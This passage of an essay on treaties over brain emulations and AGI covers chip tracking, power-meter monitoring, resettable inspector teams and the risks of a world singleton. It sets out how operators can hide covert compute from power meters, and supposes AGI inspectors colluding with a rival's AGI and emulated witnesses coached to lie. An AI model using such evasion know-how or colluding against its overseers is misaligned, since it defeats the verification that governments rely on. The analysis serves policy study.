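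At present, this favours a treaty on emulations over one on AGI. A secret site with 100,000 chips could run only about five emulated engineers, compared with 1,000 copies of an AGI at 100 chips each. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work might reduce the untraced chips to about a million. A million chips could run 50 emulated engineers or 10,000 copies of the AGI. The advantage of a treaty on emulations would shrink if better software let an emulation run on 200 chips, because a site that small looks like any other building from above.

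New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if somebody refused to cooperate.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. A power meter outside the building has the advantage that the operator cannot tamper with it. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that even a perfect meter leaves a lot of room for cheating. The energy a calculation uses depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. He can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the inspector assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most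 he can hide is

hidden operations = ((*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *N* + *E*) ÷ *c*

Here *N* is the number of declared operations, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy each might use. *E* is the uncertainty about the energy used by cooling and other overheads, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's idle time.

In the worst case, hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips could reach 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41 per cent. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell as low as 5.9 per cent. In a data centre the size of Colossus 2, 41 per cent of capacity could run about 30 emulated engineers, and 5.9 per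 cent about four. These conversions are rough because the study counted arithmetic, while an emulation mostly needs memory.

Rerunning the work would also create an ethical problem. To check an hour of a declared emulation's work, inspectors would have to put another copy of the engineer through the same hour. If the copy can suffer and the hour was painful, it would go through that pain again.

Other methods rely on patterns in the power supply. Training a large AI model makes power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in simulations, using five minutes of readings. An emulation would probably have no such rhythm. At normal speed its chips would complete 10,000 steps a second, too fast for the simulated meter to follow at 20 readings a second.

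A probe clamped to a single chip's power cables might do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took 10 million readings a second and distinguished AI training, other AI use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. But none of their 25 non-AI workloads was a brain simulation. The detector might class the engineer as non-AI work, which a treaty on AI could ignore. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read the code of such programs or develop special checks for them. A treaty on emulations would have to require one or the other for every simulation large enough to contain a person, or an operator could pass the engineer off as a weather model.

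The scan is much harder to hide, because somebody has to buy thousands of microscopes and hire people to prepare the tissue, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building controlled by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so that their employer cannot tell who reported a violation. The emulated engineer could also be a witness, but an unreliable one, because her owner could rehearse the interview with copy after copy until one told a convincing lie.

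Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. In the invented race to build data centres, each country scores 8 if both keep the cap and 10 if it alone expands. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for its rival to expand too, the cheat scores only 5. A country then gains on average by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. But if undetected cheating could win permanent control of the world, worth 100, inspectors would need to catch about 97 per cent of cheats to deter it. Current methods might catch 40 per cent, but there is little reason to trust them to catch 97 per cent.

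### Inspectors who forget

Governments may refuse inspections because inspectors see too much. To solve this, Shulman proposed using copied emulations as inspectors. Suppose two hostile countries agree to limit their emulations. Each chooses a lineage of copies whose loyalty it has tested, and every inspection team includes copies from both lineages. The team runs inside open-source software that protects its members from tampering, and all of them can examine the signals from its cameras and instruments. The teams search both countries for violations.

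Each team member has her own way to raise the alarm, so the host country's copy cannot silence the visitor. Messages are short and public, which leaves little room for codes. If a team could send only one yes or no each day, it would need more than 2,700 years to smuggle out a million-bit blueprint. The software also regularly restores the whole team to its saved states, so the visiting engineer forgets any secrets she saw, such as a missile factory she passed on the way to the data centre.

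The scheme has practical weaknesses. A team that forgets every day cannot notice a gradual change unless it keeps a sealed log. The host might also seize the machine and steal the engineer's saved state, which would give it a hostage and access to everything she knows, so the team would need a computer that both countries guard. At present prices, a team of two would cost about $700 million a year to run.

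AGIs could do most of this work without anyone scanning a brain. They could read meters, compare records and rerun declared calculations for far less money, and their owners could reset them just as easily. An emulation's main advantage would be that her government had known her for years before the scan. A government might worry that its AGI would collude with the other side's AGI, or that a rival had tampered with it during training. Simple monitoring software that both countries could check line by line would avoid some of these risks, but it would be easier to fool.

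Shulman thought countries could extend the scheme until their superorganisms formed a singleton, and that this would free emulations from the pressure to alter their minds.

### Agreement before settlement

Shulman thought this coordination had to happen before anyone dispersed into space. Afterwards, it would be too late to catch a defector. News of a violation 100 light-years away would take a century to reach Earth, and a response would take at least another century to arrive. In the meantime, the settlers could launch more probes. While everybody is still in the solar system, inspectors can watch launches and examine cargo. The parties could also put a joint team aboard every ship and require each new colony to copy that team.

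80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes a promising approach, which is to decide in advance how to allocate property in space and settle disputes about it. Progress so far is not encouraging. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, 113 countries have joined the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Luxembourg have passed laws that seem inconsistent with it because they let companies extract resources in space. SIPRI, which studies arms and conflict, reports that United Nations talks on space security stalled in 2025.

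Early rules could still help, because governments would give up little today by agreeing to divide the stars fairly. But a rule that no one can enforce after launch mainly restrains the people willing to obey it, and leaves more for those who ignore it.

### What a singleton could lock in

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as tax and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone followed it and treated other followers better than outsiders. A government that ruled only the Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach.

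The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that separate powers may never solve. It could stop arms races, keep settlers from wasting the resources of space to expand faster, and change the conditions that favor the fastest-growing lineages. Bostrom adds that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive lead might share wealth more fairly than one created by the winner. He thinks life from Earth is more likely than not to form a singleton eventually.

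His main argument against a singleton is that a whole civilisation would depend on a single authority. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, and rivals may overtake it. None of these corrections would be possible under a bad singleton. Trying to create one by force could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Caplan makes a similar argument about tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter he quotes in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Totalitarian states have rarely lasted long, and he asks whether this was inherent or just luck. He thinks the hardest problem for such a state is succession, since the Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. A totalitarian state could try to shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. A totalitarian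 world government could do this without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem and any political movement towards world government.

Emulation could solve a dictatorship's problem of succession, because an emulated dictator need never die. Resetting the loyal copies in a police force would stop them from ever having second thoughts, just as resetting Shulman's inspectors stops them from carrying secrets home. AGI could have the same effect without emulation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions built on AGI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

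Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. The difference exaggerates the danger of a peaceful union, because the 25 per cent also covers cases where a totalitarian state conquers all the others. His estimates also predate modern AI.

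80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a lower figure for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed, to get about 0.3 per cent. The chance of success is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. Under a singleton there would be no rest of the world, and if that raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, the total would be about 3 per cent. Going by these numbers, which are all guesses, a singleton created to prevent one catastrophe could make permanent totalitarianism much more likely.

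Keeping power divided is not completely safe either. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which a dictator uses AI to rule one large country for ever while the rest of the world remains free. Other countries might at least help the people living there.

### Narrower powers

A less dangerous design would give a central body only a few powers. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. But it would still have to be stronger than everyone else, and nothing outside it could stop it from adding more rules.

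It seems safer to separate finding violations from punishing them. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent violations to governments instead of enforcing the rules itself. They also recommend limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Shulman's joint teams could work the same way if they only reported what they found and each country kept its own army. But governments might argue about a report until the violator was too strong to punish.

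A narrow agreement could deal with several dangers of emulation. It could forbid scans without consent, limit the number of copies, and reassure each country that its rival was not secretly preparing to run a million emulated engineers. That reassurance would reduce the temptation to strike first. The agreement would do much less to protect a single stolen copy, especially once she could run on a few hundred chips.

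A narrow agreement would not stop AGIs from competing for resources unless it also covered the computers they run on, and those would be the hardest to cover while keeping the agreement narrow. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. One copy of a leading model may need roughly that much computing power, while the lowest estimate for an emulation is more than 600 times as much. As algorithms improved, the limit would have to fall, and inspections would spread from a few thousand data centres to universities, offices and eventually homes.
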